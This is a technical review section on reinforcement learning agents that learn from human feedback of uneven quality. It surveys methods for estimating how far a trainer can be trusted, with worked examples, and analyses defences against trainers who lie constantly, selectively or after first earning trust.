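*M3HF* (2025), a method for teams of agents that receive human feedback of mixed quality, reduces the weight of feedback as it ages and also when it appears to hurt performance. It turns each round of feedback into a new reward function and shrinks the weights of the older ones by a constant factor. After training with the new function, it measures whether performance on the original task has risen or fallen and adjusts the newest weight accordingly. This check can catch a mistake in the latest round much sooner than the gradual reduction would, provided that the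 mistake affects the original reward before the next round begins.

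## Estimating how far a trainer can be trusted

A decay schedule reduces the influence of good and bad trainers at the same rate. An agent could instead estimate how reliable its trainer is as it learns, and set β accordingly. The agent cannot check the feedback against the optimal actions, because it does not yet know them. Researchers have therefore estimated reliability from other evidence, such as the agent's own policy, the rewards it has earned, patterns in the trainer's labels, and how long the trainer hesitates.

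### Agreement with the agent's own policy

Sridharan (2011), in *Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Interaction with Non-expert Humans in Agent Domains*, compared the trainer with whatever had worked best so far. The agent keeps the N best policies it has found from environment reward, each with a score such as lines cleared per game of Tetris. It builds another policy from the trainer's praise and criticism, and measures how often that policy picks the same action as each of the N. The trainer's weight is

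w = Σ (scoreᵢ × matchᵢ) / Σ scoreᵢ

Suppose the two best policies clear 100 and 50 lines, and the trainer's policy agrees with the first 80% of the time and with the second 50% of the time. The weight w is then (100 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.5) / 150 = 0.7. The agent multiplies the trainer's feedback by w when it chooses an action, so this resembles action biasing with a β that the agent keeps recalculating.

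Four people who knew little about the games trained the agents. In Tetris they gave feedback twice per game on average, and their agents cleared significantly more lines than agents with no trainer or agents that lowered the trainer's weight after every game. In Keepaway, a simulated soccer game where one team tries to keep the ball from another, they deliberately gave wrong feedback about one time in ten, and their agents still kept the ball longer than agents without a trainer. This is a mild test, because Griffith and colleagues' action-biasing agent gained from a trainer who was wrong twice as often, without estimating reliability.

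Some agreement is also due to chance. Tetris has four possible actions, so a trainer's policy that chose at random would match about a quarter of the time and get a weight of about 0.25. A trainer who always disagreed would get a weight of zero. The agent can therefore ignore a hostile trainer, but it can't learn from one by reversing the feedback.

*Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar idea to deep reinforcement learning. The agent models the confidence and consistency of the feedback to decide whether to listen to the trainer, follow its own policy or explore. According to *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020), the agent's trust in the trainer depends on how the advice compares with the action values it has learned so far. Using a simulated trainer in the video game Minecraft,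 Lin and colleagues found that the agent learned faster, performed better and coped with highly inaccurate feedback.

Sheidlower, Short and Moore (2022), in *Environment Guided Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the rule, so that the trainer's weight rises with disagreement. Their method, CAIR, is for continuous actions, such as how hard a robot should turn a joint. It trains one network on the trainer's feedback and another on environment reward. Each produces a bell curve over possible actions, with a mean μ and a spread σ. CAIR aims for a weighted average of the two means:

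μ = w μ(trainer) + (1 − w) μ(environment), where w = min(tanh D, κ)

D measures how far apart the two curves are, and the designer sets κ, the largest share the trainer can have. CAIR gives both curves the spread of the environment network, so for a single joint D is the squared distance between the means divided by 2σ². If the means are 0.2 apart and σ is 0.4, D is 0.125 and the trainer's share is 12%. σ usually shrinks as the environment network learns and becomes more certain. At σ = 0.1, D is 2 and tanh D is 0.96, so the trainer gets the full share κ. The trainer's influence can therefore grow as the agent's knowledge becomes more dependable, and κ is the only protection against a bad trainer.

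Sheidlower and colleagues tested CAIR on a simulated robot that had to push a ball into one of the corners. Their simulated trainer praised any push, wherever the ball went. CAIR reached a 50% success rate in about 25 minutes and did much better than the algorithms without a trainer. It also learned quickly at first on a two-legged walking robot, but some of the other algorithms later overtook it. The researchers suspect the trainer had little left to teach once the robot could walk, but a trainer who keeps a permanent share of the controls could cause the same pattern. They showed results only for the best-performing simulated trainers, so the experiments provide little evidence about bad ones.

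### Estimating consistency from repeated labels

Advise relies on the designer to supply the trainer's consistency C. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* has the agent estimate C itself, using a standard statistical method called expectation-maximisation. The agent needs C to work out which action is optimal, and needs to know which action is optimal to work out C, so it alternates between the two. For an action that the trainer has labelled "right" h⁺ times and "wrong" h⁻ times, the steps are:

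1. Start with C = 0.5.
2. Calculate P, the probability that the action is optimal, from the agent's own policy and the labels, using the present value of C.
3. Set C to the expected share of correct labels, [P h⁺ + (1 − P) h⁻] / (h⁺ + h⁻).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until C stops changing.

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. The trainer has labelled the first "right" eight times and "wrong" twice, and has not commented on the second. The agent's own policy gives the first action a 90% chance of being best. With C = 0.5 the labels carry no information, so P is 0.9 and the new estimate of C is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10 = 0.74. With C at 0.74, the labels strongly favour the first action, so P rises above 0.999 and C settles at 0.8. If the agent's policy had given the first action a 10% chance instead, C would have settled at 0.2 with the same labels.

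The agent then averages these estimates over the states and actions it encounters to get a single C for each trainer. An estimate gets more weight if the trainer has given many labels in that state and the agent's action values there are far from zero, which is a rough sign that it has learned something. At each update, the agent multiplies the weight of all earlier evidence by a forgetting factor of 0.98. If every estimate had the same weight, evidence from 100 updates ago would count for about 13% as much as new evidence. This lets C follow a trainer who gets better or worse. However, the agent does not discount the label counts, so after a trainer changes criteria, each estimate still mixes old labels with new ones.

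In the Pac-Man test with a single trainer, a trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, once the agent had learned to reverse the labels. Another test used eight trainers with consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9, each commenting on one action in five. The agent's estimates of these consistencies converged to the true values, and it learned faster than an agent that assumed C = 0.8 for every trainer and almost as fast as one given the true values. The results are averages over 200 runs. Each run lasted 2,000 episodes, which is a long time for people to keep commenting.

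When there are several trainers, the agent multiplies their evidence together. A "right" from a trainer with C = 0.9 multiplies the odds of an action by 9, while a "right" from one with C = 0.2 divides them by 4. This assumes the trainers make mistakes independently. If eight people shared the nervous trainer's dislike of the cliff edge, the agent would treat one misconception as eight independent pieces of evidence.

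In *Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition Using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback*, Yamagata, Santos-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) tested an earlier version on recordings of ten people in a house. The agent chose between a low-power and a high-power way of analysing the movements of a person wearing a wristband. The trainers were two programs, one using motion detectors and the other using cameras, whose error rates nobody had set in advance. The agent learned faster than with Q-learning alone and reached a higher reward. They did not compare it with an agent that assumed a fixed C, so the gain could come from having any feedback rather than from estimating C.

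### Judging feedback by the rewards that follow

Action values take time to learn, but an agent knows the total reward of an episode as soon as it ends. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used these totals in REPaIR (Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources), which filters the feedback before passing it to an ordinary combination scheme. For each combination of state, action and label, the agent remembers the best total reward of any episode in which it occurred. It then scales that total to lie between 0 and 1:

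t = (best total for this combination − lowest such total) / (highest such total − lowest such total)

Trust in praise is t, and trust in criticism is 1 − t. The agent keeps the feedback if trust is at or above an upper threshold, inverts it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise. Suppose the remembered totals range from −100 to 90, and a praised action has a best total of 71. Trust in that praise is (71 + 100)/(90 + 100) = 171/190 = 0.9. Trust in criticism of the same action would be 0.1. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.85, which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used for control sharing, the agent would keep the praise, but it would discard the criticism if the trainer had given that instead.

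The test of REPaIR used a simulated task in which an agent had to place four objects in one bin and two in another, then declare the task finished. The agent received a reward of 100 for finishing correctly, −10 for finishing too early and −1 for every other move. The simulated trainer gave correct feedback in a randomly chosen share of states and wrong feedback in the rest, so its errors were systematic, unlike the random errors in most of the tests of Advise.

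For each scheme, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues ran REPaIR with the trust parameter fixed at 0.8 and compared it with ten versions of the scheme without REPaIR, each with a different trust parameter. The first number in each cell is the percentage of these versions that REPaIR significantly outperformed, and the second is the percentage that significantly outperformed REPaIR. Each result is an average over 30 runs of 100 episodes.

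| Scheme | 0% of states correct | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control sharing | 70 / 20 | 70 / 20 | 80 / 0 | 0 / 40 | 0 / 40 | 30 / 50 |
| Action biasing | 70 / 20 | 70 / 10 | 100 / 0 | 30 / 40 | 30 / 30 | 10 / 60 |
| Advise | 50 / 40 | 60 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 50 / 30 | 50 / 20 | 60 / 30 |

REPaIR helped most when the trainer was wrong in more than half the states. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues write that it matched or improved performance at 83% of feedback levels for control sharing and action biasing, and at all levels for Advise. But when the trainer was correct in 60% or 80% of states, control sharing with REPaIR never significantly beat any of the ten versions, and did worse than four of them.

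With perfect feedback, REPaIR did worse than half the versions of control sharing and 60% of those of action biasing. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues explain that an agent that trusts a perfect trainer completely gets the full benefit of the feedback. The trust formula may also contribute, because it judges an action by the best episode in which the action occurred. For example, the agent might put a fifth object into the first bin, receive correct criticism from the trainer, then take the object out again and finish. It earns 92, two points below the maximum of 94. If the lowest remembered total is −110, the trust in the criticism is 1 − 202/204, or about 0.01. This is below a lower threshold of 0.05, so the agent would treat the criticism as praise. REPaIR can detect wrong feedback about disastrous actions, but it may distrust correct criticism of small mistakes that the agent can undo.

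REPaIR did better than Q-learning without a trainer when at least 60% of states had correct feedback, or at least 80% when it was used with control sharing. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues report no such advantage at lower levels. Inverting wrong feedback therefore seems to have limited the harm from a bad trainer without making that trainer useful. Expectation-maximisation did make use of trainers who were nearly always wrong, but the two tests differ in several ways, including the number of episodes.

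These results don't show whether REPaIR is better than decay. The control-sharing and action-biasing agents lowered the trainer's influence by 0.01% after each episode, or only about 1% over 100 episodes. Multiplying it by 0.99 after each episode would have removed 63% in the same time. REPaIR also has a lower and an upper threshold to set, which were 0.05 and 0.85 for control sharing, 0 and 0.95 for action biasing, and 0.05 and 0.35 for Advise. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues say that the thresholds depend on the task and the scheme but not on the trainer, so having to set them is still an improvement over having to know C.

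They also had a real robot arm learn to grasp a cup by moving over a 4 × 4 grid. An object detector acted as the trainer, praising moves towards the cup. The arm completely hid the cup from the camera in a quarter of the positions and partly hid it in another eighth, so the errors arose naturally and depended on the state. Over 40 episodes, Advise with REPaIR scored a total of 1,788, compared with 1,680 for Advise with C = 0.8 and 1,027 with C = 0.2. With only five runs of each, the differences were not significant (p = 0.44), so the test shows that the method runs on real hardware but not that it improves learning.

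### Looking for signs of doubt

A person who isn't sure may hesitate or frown, and the agent can use this from the first piece of advice onwards. Scherf, Turan and Koert, in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), combined such signs with two other cues in a method called LUNAA. It deals with action advice, where the trainer suggests an action before the agent moves. Each cue gives a score between 0 and 1 for a suggestion in a particular state:

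- Consistency depends on how often the trainer has made the same suggestion among the last ten in that state. Nine out of ten gives 0.8, six gives 0.2, and five or fewer gives 0.
- Retrospective optimality uses the REPaIR formula, adapted to suggestions.
- Behavioural cues are the trainer's response time and the amount of facial movement.

The agent's trust is the lowest of the three scores, so one low score is enough to reduce it. LUNAA also gradually raises the agent's confidence in its own values on a schedule. The agent rejects a suggestion with a probability equal to this self-confidence or to one minus its trust, whichever is higher. The schedule therefore eventually ends a mistake's influence, even if all three cues miss it.

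Scherf and colleagues first tested LUNAA on a 4 × 5 grid with simulated advice that was wrong in only one state. When the wrong advice varied, an agent using the first two cues learned significantly faster than one using only the schedule or one with no advice. When the trainer made the same wrong suggestion every time, the two cues gave no advantage over the schedule, and both agents learned more slowly than the agent without advice. A repeated mistake looks consistent, and the agent can't tell that following it reduces its reward until it has found a better action.

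Adding simulated behavioural cues solved this problem. The agent then learned faster than all the others, but in that test the cues misjudged the trainer's certainty only 5% of the time. When half the wrong suggestions looked confident, the agent did worse than with no advice. Errors in the other direction did less harm, and the agent still learned faster than without advice when half the correct suggestions looked uncertain.

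Scherf and colleagues had 28 people advise a robot that sorted objects by weight, which the participants couldn't see. In one experiment, the objects and boxes had matching colours unrelated to weight, so participants often gave wrong advice about where to put objects, though their advice about picking them up was sensible. The researchers recorded the advice and used it in simulated training. The agent with the first two cues learned significantly faster than both the agent with only the schedule and an agent without advice.

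This success probably depended on what the robot could observe. Its states included the weight on its arm but not the colour of the object. A person who always sorted by colour would therefore recommend different boxes for objects of the same weight, and the robot would treat this advice as inconsistent. If the state had included colour, the same person's advice would have looked entirely consistent, as in the grid test, where the two cues failed.

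Response times were a poor guide to accuracy when people didn't know they were wrong. Participants who never learned whether the robot had sorted correctly took a median of 1.60 seconds to choose a box and 1.81 seconds to give advice unrelated to sorting, even though they made more mistakes when choosing a box. In an experiment where people knew that weight mattered but saw unfamiliar objects, they took 2.56 seconds to choose a box for those objects and 1.27 seconds to give advice unrelated to sorting. Hesitation is therefore a sign of doubt, which only sometimes indicates error. Facial movement didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice, and Scherf and colleagues had to exclude seven bearded participants because their software couldn't read the faces well enough. The researchers measured these cues in people but did not show that using them made the robot learn faster.

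### A belief about the kind of adviser

In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) treat the adviser's reliability as a hidden fact about the world, which the agent infers in the same way as other things it can't see. The agent considers several types of adviser, each with a rationality coefficient λ. An adviser suggests action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(λQ(s,a)). At λ = 0 the suggestions are random, and a higher λ makes the adviser more likely to suggest the best action.

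Suppose three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, and the agent initially considers adviser types 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 equally likely. A random adviser (type 0) would recommend the worst action 33% of the time, type 1 would do so 9% of the time, type 2 1.6% of the time, and the other two almost never. If the adviser recommends that action, Bayes' rule raises the agent's belief that the adviser is random from 20% to 76%. In practice, the agent often doesn't know which state it is in, so it updates its beliefs about the state and the adviser together. A surprising suggestion can mean that the adviser is unreliable or that the adviser has seen something the agent hasn't.

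In one test, the agent played Tag, a game in which it has to find and catch a moving opponent. Without advice, it averaged −10.7 per trial. With a type 1 adviser, an agent that always obeyed averaged −13.7, while one with a belief over adviser types averaged −8.0, the same as an agent that knew the adviser's true type. With a type 5 adviser, the obedient agent averaged −3.3 and the other two each averaged −2.8.

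Asmar and Kochenderfer also let the agent decide when to ask for a suggestion. In Tag, asking uses up a move while the opponent keeps moving. With a random adviser, an agent that assumed type 5 asked about 22 times per trial and averaged −15.0. An agent with a belief over types asked once every three trials and averaged −11.3, slightly worse than having no adviser.

Advisers can also change, so another version of the agent assumed a 5% chance at each step that the adviser had switched to a different type. This version recovered much faster when a good adviser turned bad. When the adviser was always random, it kept reconsidering, asked nearly six times per trial and averaged −12.6. As with a decay schedule, the designer has to guess in advance how quickly the trainer will change.

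The main limitation is that the agent needs correct action values to interpret the suggestions. Asmar and Kochenderfer calculated these before the tests by solving the task without an adviser. Their agent knew the rules and rewards and was uncertain only about its situation. An agent that learns from both a trainer and environment reward has to decide whether to trust the trainer while it is still learning those values.

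### Filtering without environment reward

*CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) checks the trainer's labels against each other, without using action values or environment reward. It builds on Deep COACH, an algorithm that learns only from the trainer and makes praised actions more likely and criticised ones less likely. It adds a classifier, a neural network that predicts the trainer's label from the state and the action. The classifier starts with a few dozen labels known to be correct.

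The method ranks the labels in each batch of feedback by how badly they fit the classifier's predictions. If the designer knows that 30% of labels are wrong, the agent keeps the 70% that fit best. It also flips some of the worst-fitting labels and keeps those, because there are only two possible labels, so the opposite of a wrong one must be right. The agent and the classifier then both train on the cleaned batch.

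With 30% of the labels wrong, the method learned to balance a pole, land a simulated spacecraft and fetch a key to open a door, and it outperformed unfiltered Deep COACH in all three tasks. At 40% it still did best, but its performance on the pole was unstable and the spacecraft no longer met the standard for a successful landing. The filter mainly reduces how much feedback the agent needs. These tests limited the number of labels, and with unlimited labels unfiltered Deep COACH also learned to balance the pole at 40%, because correct labels eventually outnumber wrong ones.

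Li and colleagues assume that errors are random, equally likely for every label, and occur at a known rate, which the other methods try to estimate. Their method also needs the small set of correct labels. It still worked on the pole task when 10% or 20% of the labels in that set were wrong, but its performance began to suffer at 30%.

A filter like Li and colleagues' doesn't require the environment reward to be correct. If a household robot's reward doesn't account for chairs, and the robot uses that reward to judge its owner's feedback, it will learn to ignore complaints about them. The filter would keep those complaints as long as they were consistent. It would also keep any mistake the owner made consistently, since it has nothing else to check the labels against.

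### Mistakes in only some situations

Most people are competent at some parts of a task and wrong about others. An agent can detect this only if it estimates trust separately for each situation, rather than for the trainer as a whole.

| Method | What gets its own trust estimate | Effect of a mistake repeated in a few states |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the best policies | Each trainer | Averaged away |
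| Expectation-maximisation | Each trainer | Averaged away |
| Belief over adviser types | Each adviser, with changes over time | Averaged away |
| REPaIR | Each state, action and label | Detectable if the mistake costs a lot of reward |
| LUNAA | Each state and action | Detectable if advice varies, better rewards turn up or the trainer hesitates |
| CANDERE-COACH | Each label | Learned as correct |

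CAIR is missing from the table because it never estimates whether the trainer is right. The weight it gives the trainer varies from state to state, but is highest where the trainer and the environment reward disagree most.

Averaging C across situations can make a local mistake worse. Suppose the nervous trainer is right in 90% of situations and wrong at the cliff edge. As the agent's estimate of C rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the estimate becomes more accurate overall, but each mistaken label at the edge now changes the odds by a factor of 9. A lower estimate would have been safer there. The expectation-maximisation method calculates a separate C for each state and action, then averages them. Its developers suggest estimating consistency for groups of states, which would preserve some of that information.

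REPaIR would handle the cliff better. Suppose the agent has completed both routes, with totals of −6 along the edge and −8 along the top, and its lowest remembered total is −106 after a fall. The trainer's criticism of moving right has a trust of 0, so the agent turns it into praise. The praise for moving up has a trust of 0.98, so the agent keeps it. The agent now treats both moves as praised and can use its own values to choose between them.

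Separate estimates for each state need more experience, however. An agent that has visited a state twice has very little evidence of how reliable the trainer is there. The problem is worse in continuous tasks, which Kessler Faulkner and colleagues leave to future work.

### When the trainer knows more than the agent

Trainers are most useful at the start, when the agent knows least and is least able to judge them. In the earlier example of expectation-maximisation, the agent's policy gave the action a 90% chance of being best. If it had given 51%, the estimate of C would have risen from 0.5 to 0.80 in five rounds. With 49%, it would have fallen to 0.20 just as quickly. The same ten labels can therefore make the trainer look fairly reliable or mostly wrong, depending on a slight preference that the agent may have formed by chance in its first few moves.

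The method reduces this danger by giving little weight to estimates from states where the action values are still close to zero. Its developers point out that this works only if the values start near zero. With the low starting values that worked well for Knox and Stone's combined learners, the method would treat an agent's values as well established before the agent had learned anything.

The problem can also persist beyond the early stages of learning if the trainer sees further ahead than the agent. Suppose an agent at a junction has found an exit to the left worth 1, but has not yet found a goal worth 20, ten steps to the right. A trainer praises turning right. The agent's values favour the exit, so any method that relies on agreement with those values counts the praise as an error. Expectation-maximisation could then estimate the trainer's C at this junction as 0.2. If the agent used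 that local estimate, more praise for turning right would make it less likely to turn right, and so less likely to find the goal and discover that the trainer was correct.

Averaging helps when the trainer knows more than the agent at one junction, because the trainer's good record elsewhere keeps C high. For the same reason, it hides a trainer's mistake at the cliff. The agent can't tell these cases apart, since in both the trainer contradicts the agent's values in one place and agrees with them everywhere else. A designer choosing between global and local trust therefore has to guess which case is more common.

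Judging feedback by total reward lets the agent assess it sooner. Once the agent has reached the distant goal, REPaIR gives high trust to praise for every step of that route. One-step Q-learning with values that start at zero moves the reward back by about one step per episode, so it would need around ten successes before the reward affected its values at the junction. But before the first success, REPaIR can be badly wrong. After one episode all the totals are equal, so the trust formula divides zero by zero. If the first episode scores −60 and the second −62, the formula stretches this difference to a range from 0 to 1. Praise given only in the second episode gets a trust of 0, and the agent inverts it.

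Distrust can also prevent an agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it. Asmar and Kochenderfer ran a second test in which a rover looks for valuable rocks and each question to the adviser reduces its reward by 1. With the best adviser, an agent that assumed the adviser was good earned a reward of 11.8 per trial, compared with 10.2 for an agent without an adviser. The agents with a belief over adviser types never asked, however good the adviser was. Given their initial beliefs, one answer didn't seem worth the penalty, so they never found out that a good adviser's answers were worth it. Not asking was the better choice with a random adviser, who reduced the trusting agent's reward to 3.2.

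An agent can avoid this circularity only by using part of its training to gather evidence that doesn't depend on its present values. Golowich and Moitra's algorithm does this by reserving part of the run for exploration that ignores the advice. An agent could also follow the trainer for some complete episodes, chosen at random, ignore the trainer in others, and compare the total rewards. If the advice raised the average total by 2 and totals had a standard deviation of 5, the agent would need about 50 episodes of each kind before the difference was twice its standard error. That is practical in a simulator but slow with a person watching, and a trainer who behaved well during the trial and lied afterwards would still pass it.

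## Trainers who mislead on purpose

Dishonest trainers can lie in different ways, which call for different defences. A constant liar inverts every label. A selective liar tells the truth except in a few chosen situations. A patient liar is honest until the agent trusts them, then starts lying.

### The constant liar

A trainer who always lies is harmless once the agent has identified them, because the agent can reverse their labels and learn as much as it would from correct ones. The agent with eight trainers learned this way from those who were usually wrong.

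Once an agent knows that a teacher is always wrong, it can learn as much from that teacher's yes-or-no labels as from an honest teacher's, but it learns less from the teacher's suggested actions. In *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning* (2025), a teacher who gives wrong advice always recommends the worst action. With five actions, an agent that knows the teacher is always wrong can rule out the recommended action but still has to choose among the other four, whereas an honest teacher would have told it which action to take.

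Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each trainer a trust value that can be negative. Their method learns from preferences alone, without environment reward, so the agent is not a combined learner. Simulated trainers compare pairs of recorded attempts at a task and pick the better one. From these choices the agent learns a reward model R and a trust value α for each trainer. It assumes that a trainer prefers attempt i to attempt j with probability

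σ(α [R(i) − R(j)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

If attempt i is better by 2 points, a trainer with α = 1 prefers it 88% of the time, one with α = 0 half the time, and one with α = −1 only 12% of the time. Training raises α for trainers who agree with the reward model and lowers it below zero for those who consistently disagree. A negative α reverses the effect of a trainer's choices on the reward model.

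In one test, a simulated robot arm had to sweep an object into a target, and one of its four trainers always lied. With a method that Hosseini and colleagues built on PEBBLE, the arm succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for an arm trained on the true reward. With PEBBLE itself, which treats all trainers as equally reliable, the success rate stayed near zero. In a walking task with two honest trainers and two random ones, adding a fifth trainer who always lied helped more than adding a fifth who answered at random. After 500 comparisons, the score was 533 with the liar and 263 with the extra random trainer, though the gap had closed by 3,000 comparisons.

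The method has trouble telling who is lying. Reversing R and the sign of every α leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the trainers' choices fit both versions equally well. Hosseini and colleagues start with R at zero and equal trust in every trainer, which makes the first updates follow the majority. The agent learned the right reward in all 200 simulated runs with three honest trainers and one liar, and the reversed reward in all 200 with one honest trainer and three liars.

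They suggest external anchors as a topic for future work. A learner that combines human feedback with environment reward already has an anchor in that reward. It may not need much reward data, because the only doubt is whether the sign of the reward model is reversed. If the model rates falling off a cliff above reaching the goal, the environment reward from the first few falls will show that its ratings are reversed.

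A single trust value can't show that a trainer lies only in chosen situations, just as it can't show where an honest trainer tends to make mistakes. When Hosseini and colleagues had a trainer lie in a random quarter or half of comparisons, the trust value α settled near zero or slightly above it. That suits random lies, but not lies confined to chosen situations.

### Lies in chosen situations

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies evaluators who are honest in most situations, but most of whom are dishonest in the situations that matter. In each round, the agent sees a description of the situation, picks an action and receives a score from every evaluator, but doesn't see the true reward. Its action doesn't affect the next situation, so there are no delayed consequences.

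They prove that an agent with nothing but these scores can't solve the problem. For example, suppose two of ten evaluators are honest. In a disputed situation, evaluators 1 and 2 favour going left, 3 and 4 favour going right, and the other six rate both actions equally. If 1 and 2 are the honest pair, left is correct, and if 3 and 4 are, right is correct. The agent receives the same scores in both cases, so it goes left equally often in both, and in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. Taking a mean or a median doesn't help, and neither do the evaluators' records elsewhere if everyone is honest there. The agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate for as long as such situations arise. (The proof printed in the paper uses a different pair of cases, in which the evaluators all agree in one and disagree in the other, so the agent could tell them apart. The example here avoids that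 problem.)

Ghasemi and Crowley's solution is to add audits. In each round there is a probability p that the agent learns whether its action was really good. It uses these rounds to train a model for each evaluator that predicts from the situation whether to trust them, and it weights their scores accordingly. Ignoring logarithms, the regret over T rounds grows at most as

√(Tv/p) + d√T + εT

where d is the number of features that describe a situation, v measures how complicated the boundary between an evaluator's honest and dishonest situations can be, and ε is the bias the agent tolerates in an evaluator it trusts. Cutting audits from 20% of rounds to 5% doubles the first term. The last term grows in proportion to T, so the bound allows steady losses if even the trusted evaluators are slightly biased. Audits must also reach the situations where people lie. If these make up 1% of rounds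 and the agent audits 5% of rounds, it gets a relevant audit about once in 2,000 rounds.

The simulation had two honest evaluators, three who reported the true reward in half of all situations and inverted it in the rest, and five who gave every action a score near 1. Agents that used the evaluators' scores without audits kept losing reward, and taking the median score was worse than using the scores as they were. With audits, total regret levelled off near 100. Performance improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5% and then changed little.

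Ghasemi and Crowley describe this as an 80% adversarial majority, but the five flatterers favour no action over another. The three liars lie in half of the situations, where they outnumber the two honest trainers by one. In the other half, they give honest feedback too. It is also unclear how much the trust models contributed, because Ghasemi and Crowley list an agent that learns only from audits among their comparisons but don't mention it when they describe the results.

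### When environment reward can serve as the audit

An audit, as Ghasemi and Crowley use the term, immediately shows whether a single action was good, and it happens at random times that the evaluators can't influence. Environment reward comes close to this in some tasks. If a malicious trainer praises stepping off the cliff, the agent loses 100 points on the same move, so a single fall shows that the praise was false. A trainer who recommends the detour along the top row is harder to expose, because the agent has to complete both routes before it can see that the detour takes two more moves.

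When reward comes late, it reflects many actions at once. Suppose a chess trainer lies about one type of position, and following the advice lowers the agent's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. The agent would need to follow the advice in about 200 games and ignore it in another 200 before the difference reached twice its standard error. If the trainer might be lying about ten types of position, the agent needs a separate comparison for each, and an agent that has never won a game can't make any of them.

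Action values can shorten the delay because they account for an action's later consequences. In *Peer Learning* (2023), agents learning simulated movement tasks recommended actions to one another. They learned to ignore untrustworthy peers even when bad advice did not reduce their short-term reward. Action values help only after the agent has learned reasonable estimates of them. Guo, Norman and Gerding point out in *MTIRL* (2022) that filtering advice by comparing action values works poorly when environment reward is very sparse.

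A trainer can also influence which actions the environment reward covers. Ghasemi and Crowley's audits arrive at random, but an agent gets environment reward only for actions it has taken. A trainer who lies selectively and controls the agent's moves near the goal can therefore keep it from ever collecting the reward that would expose the lie, unless some of the agent's exploration ignores the trainer. All of this assumes that the environment reward is correct. If it isn't, Everitt and colleagues' impossibility result also applies to using that reward as an audit.

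### Earning trust first

A trainer can earn an agent's trust and then exploit the time the agent takes to revise it. Suppose the agent updates its estimate of C at a rate of 0.02, so that each lie it recognises multiplies the estimate by 0.98. If the trainer has raised the estimate to 0.9, it takes 30 recognised lies to bring it below 0.5. The first lie does the most damage, because at C = 0.9 it changes the odds by a factor of 9.

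This calculation assumes that the agent recognises every lie, which it can do only with the help of environment reward or some other outside check. Any lies it mistakes for the truth push the estimate back up. If the trainer always lies, the estimate settles near the share of lies that the agent misses. An agent that misses 60% of them ends up at about 0.6 and keeps trusting the trainer indefinitely.

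Inverting a distrusted trainer's labels can also reverse honest ones. The agent that estimates C by expectation-maximisation applies its latest estimate to all stored labels, so once the estimate falls below 0.5, it reverses even those the trainer gave while still honest. The trainer can then mislead the agent with honest labels until the estimate rises again. REPaIR avoids reversing honest labels in other states because it decides whether to invert labels separately for each state.

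Faster updating exposes a patient liar sooner, but it also lets the liar regain trust sooner. At a rate of 0.1, six recognised lies bring the estimate of C below 0.5. Ten truthful labels then bring it back above 0.8, compared with 47 at a rate of 0.02. Researchers who study trust in computer networks call alternating between honest and dishonest behaviour an on-off attack. *A Prospect Theoretic Approach for Trust Management in IoT Networks* (2018) reports the same trade-off. Its exponentially weighted average, which works like the estimate of C, detected attacks quickly but also let attackers recover their reputation quickly.

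One defence is to make trust fall faster than it rises, as *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) recommends. *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) describes a simulation in which a networked computer behaved well for five tasks and reached a trust value of 0.82. With a forgetting factor and a circuit breaker, the system reacted at the sixth task, and trust rose only slowly afterwards.

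This defence also penalises honest trainers who make mistakes. Suppose the estimate of a trainer's accuracy falls at a rate of 0.1 after a wrong label and rises at a rate of 0.02 after a correct one. A liar whose estimate has dropped below 0.5 then needs 48 truthful labels to get back to 0.8. But the estimate for an honest trainer who is right 90% of the time stays around 0.64, so each of their labels changes the odds by a factor of 1.8 instead of 9.

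A liar may also return under a new name. *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this whitewashing. An agent that learns from anonymous members of the public has little protection against it, because every new account starts with a clean record.

### How much a patient liar can gain

Two papers calculate how much harm a liar can do when the correct answer is revealed after every round. A forecaster combines yes-or-no predictions from two experts, and multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed factor below 1 whenever that expert is wrong. One expert is honest and right with probability μ, while the other knows the answers and wants the forecaster to fail.

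*Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) shows that if a malicious expert has to plan every answer in advance, lying every time is close to the best plan. The forecaster soon ignores that expert, and the average forecasting error settles at 1 − μ, the honest expert's own error rate.

Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020) prove in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* that a liar who reacts to the forecaster can do better. For example, suppose μ is 0.8 and each mistake halves an expert's weight. The liar starts with half the total weight and lies, which reduces their share to a third. They then tell the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores their share to a half, and then they lie again. This raises the forecaster's average error from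 0.2 to about 0.227. Bayraktar and colleagues also prove that no strategy can push the error above 1 − μ², which is 0.36 in this example.

As a defence, they shrink the forecaster's adjustments over time, and claim that this brings the average error back to 0.2 whatever the liar does. The claim relies on a standard theorem in which the forecaster recalculates the weights in every round from each expert's total number of mistakes. The update rule printed in the paper instead multiplies the previous weights by factors that approach 1. Early rounds therefore count for more than late ones, so a liar can benefit from telling the truth at first and lying later. After 1,000 truthful rounds, the liar could lie about 560 times before the honest expert regained the larger weight. The forecaster's average error over the whole run would be about 0.36.

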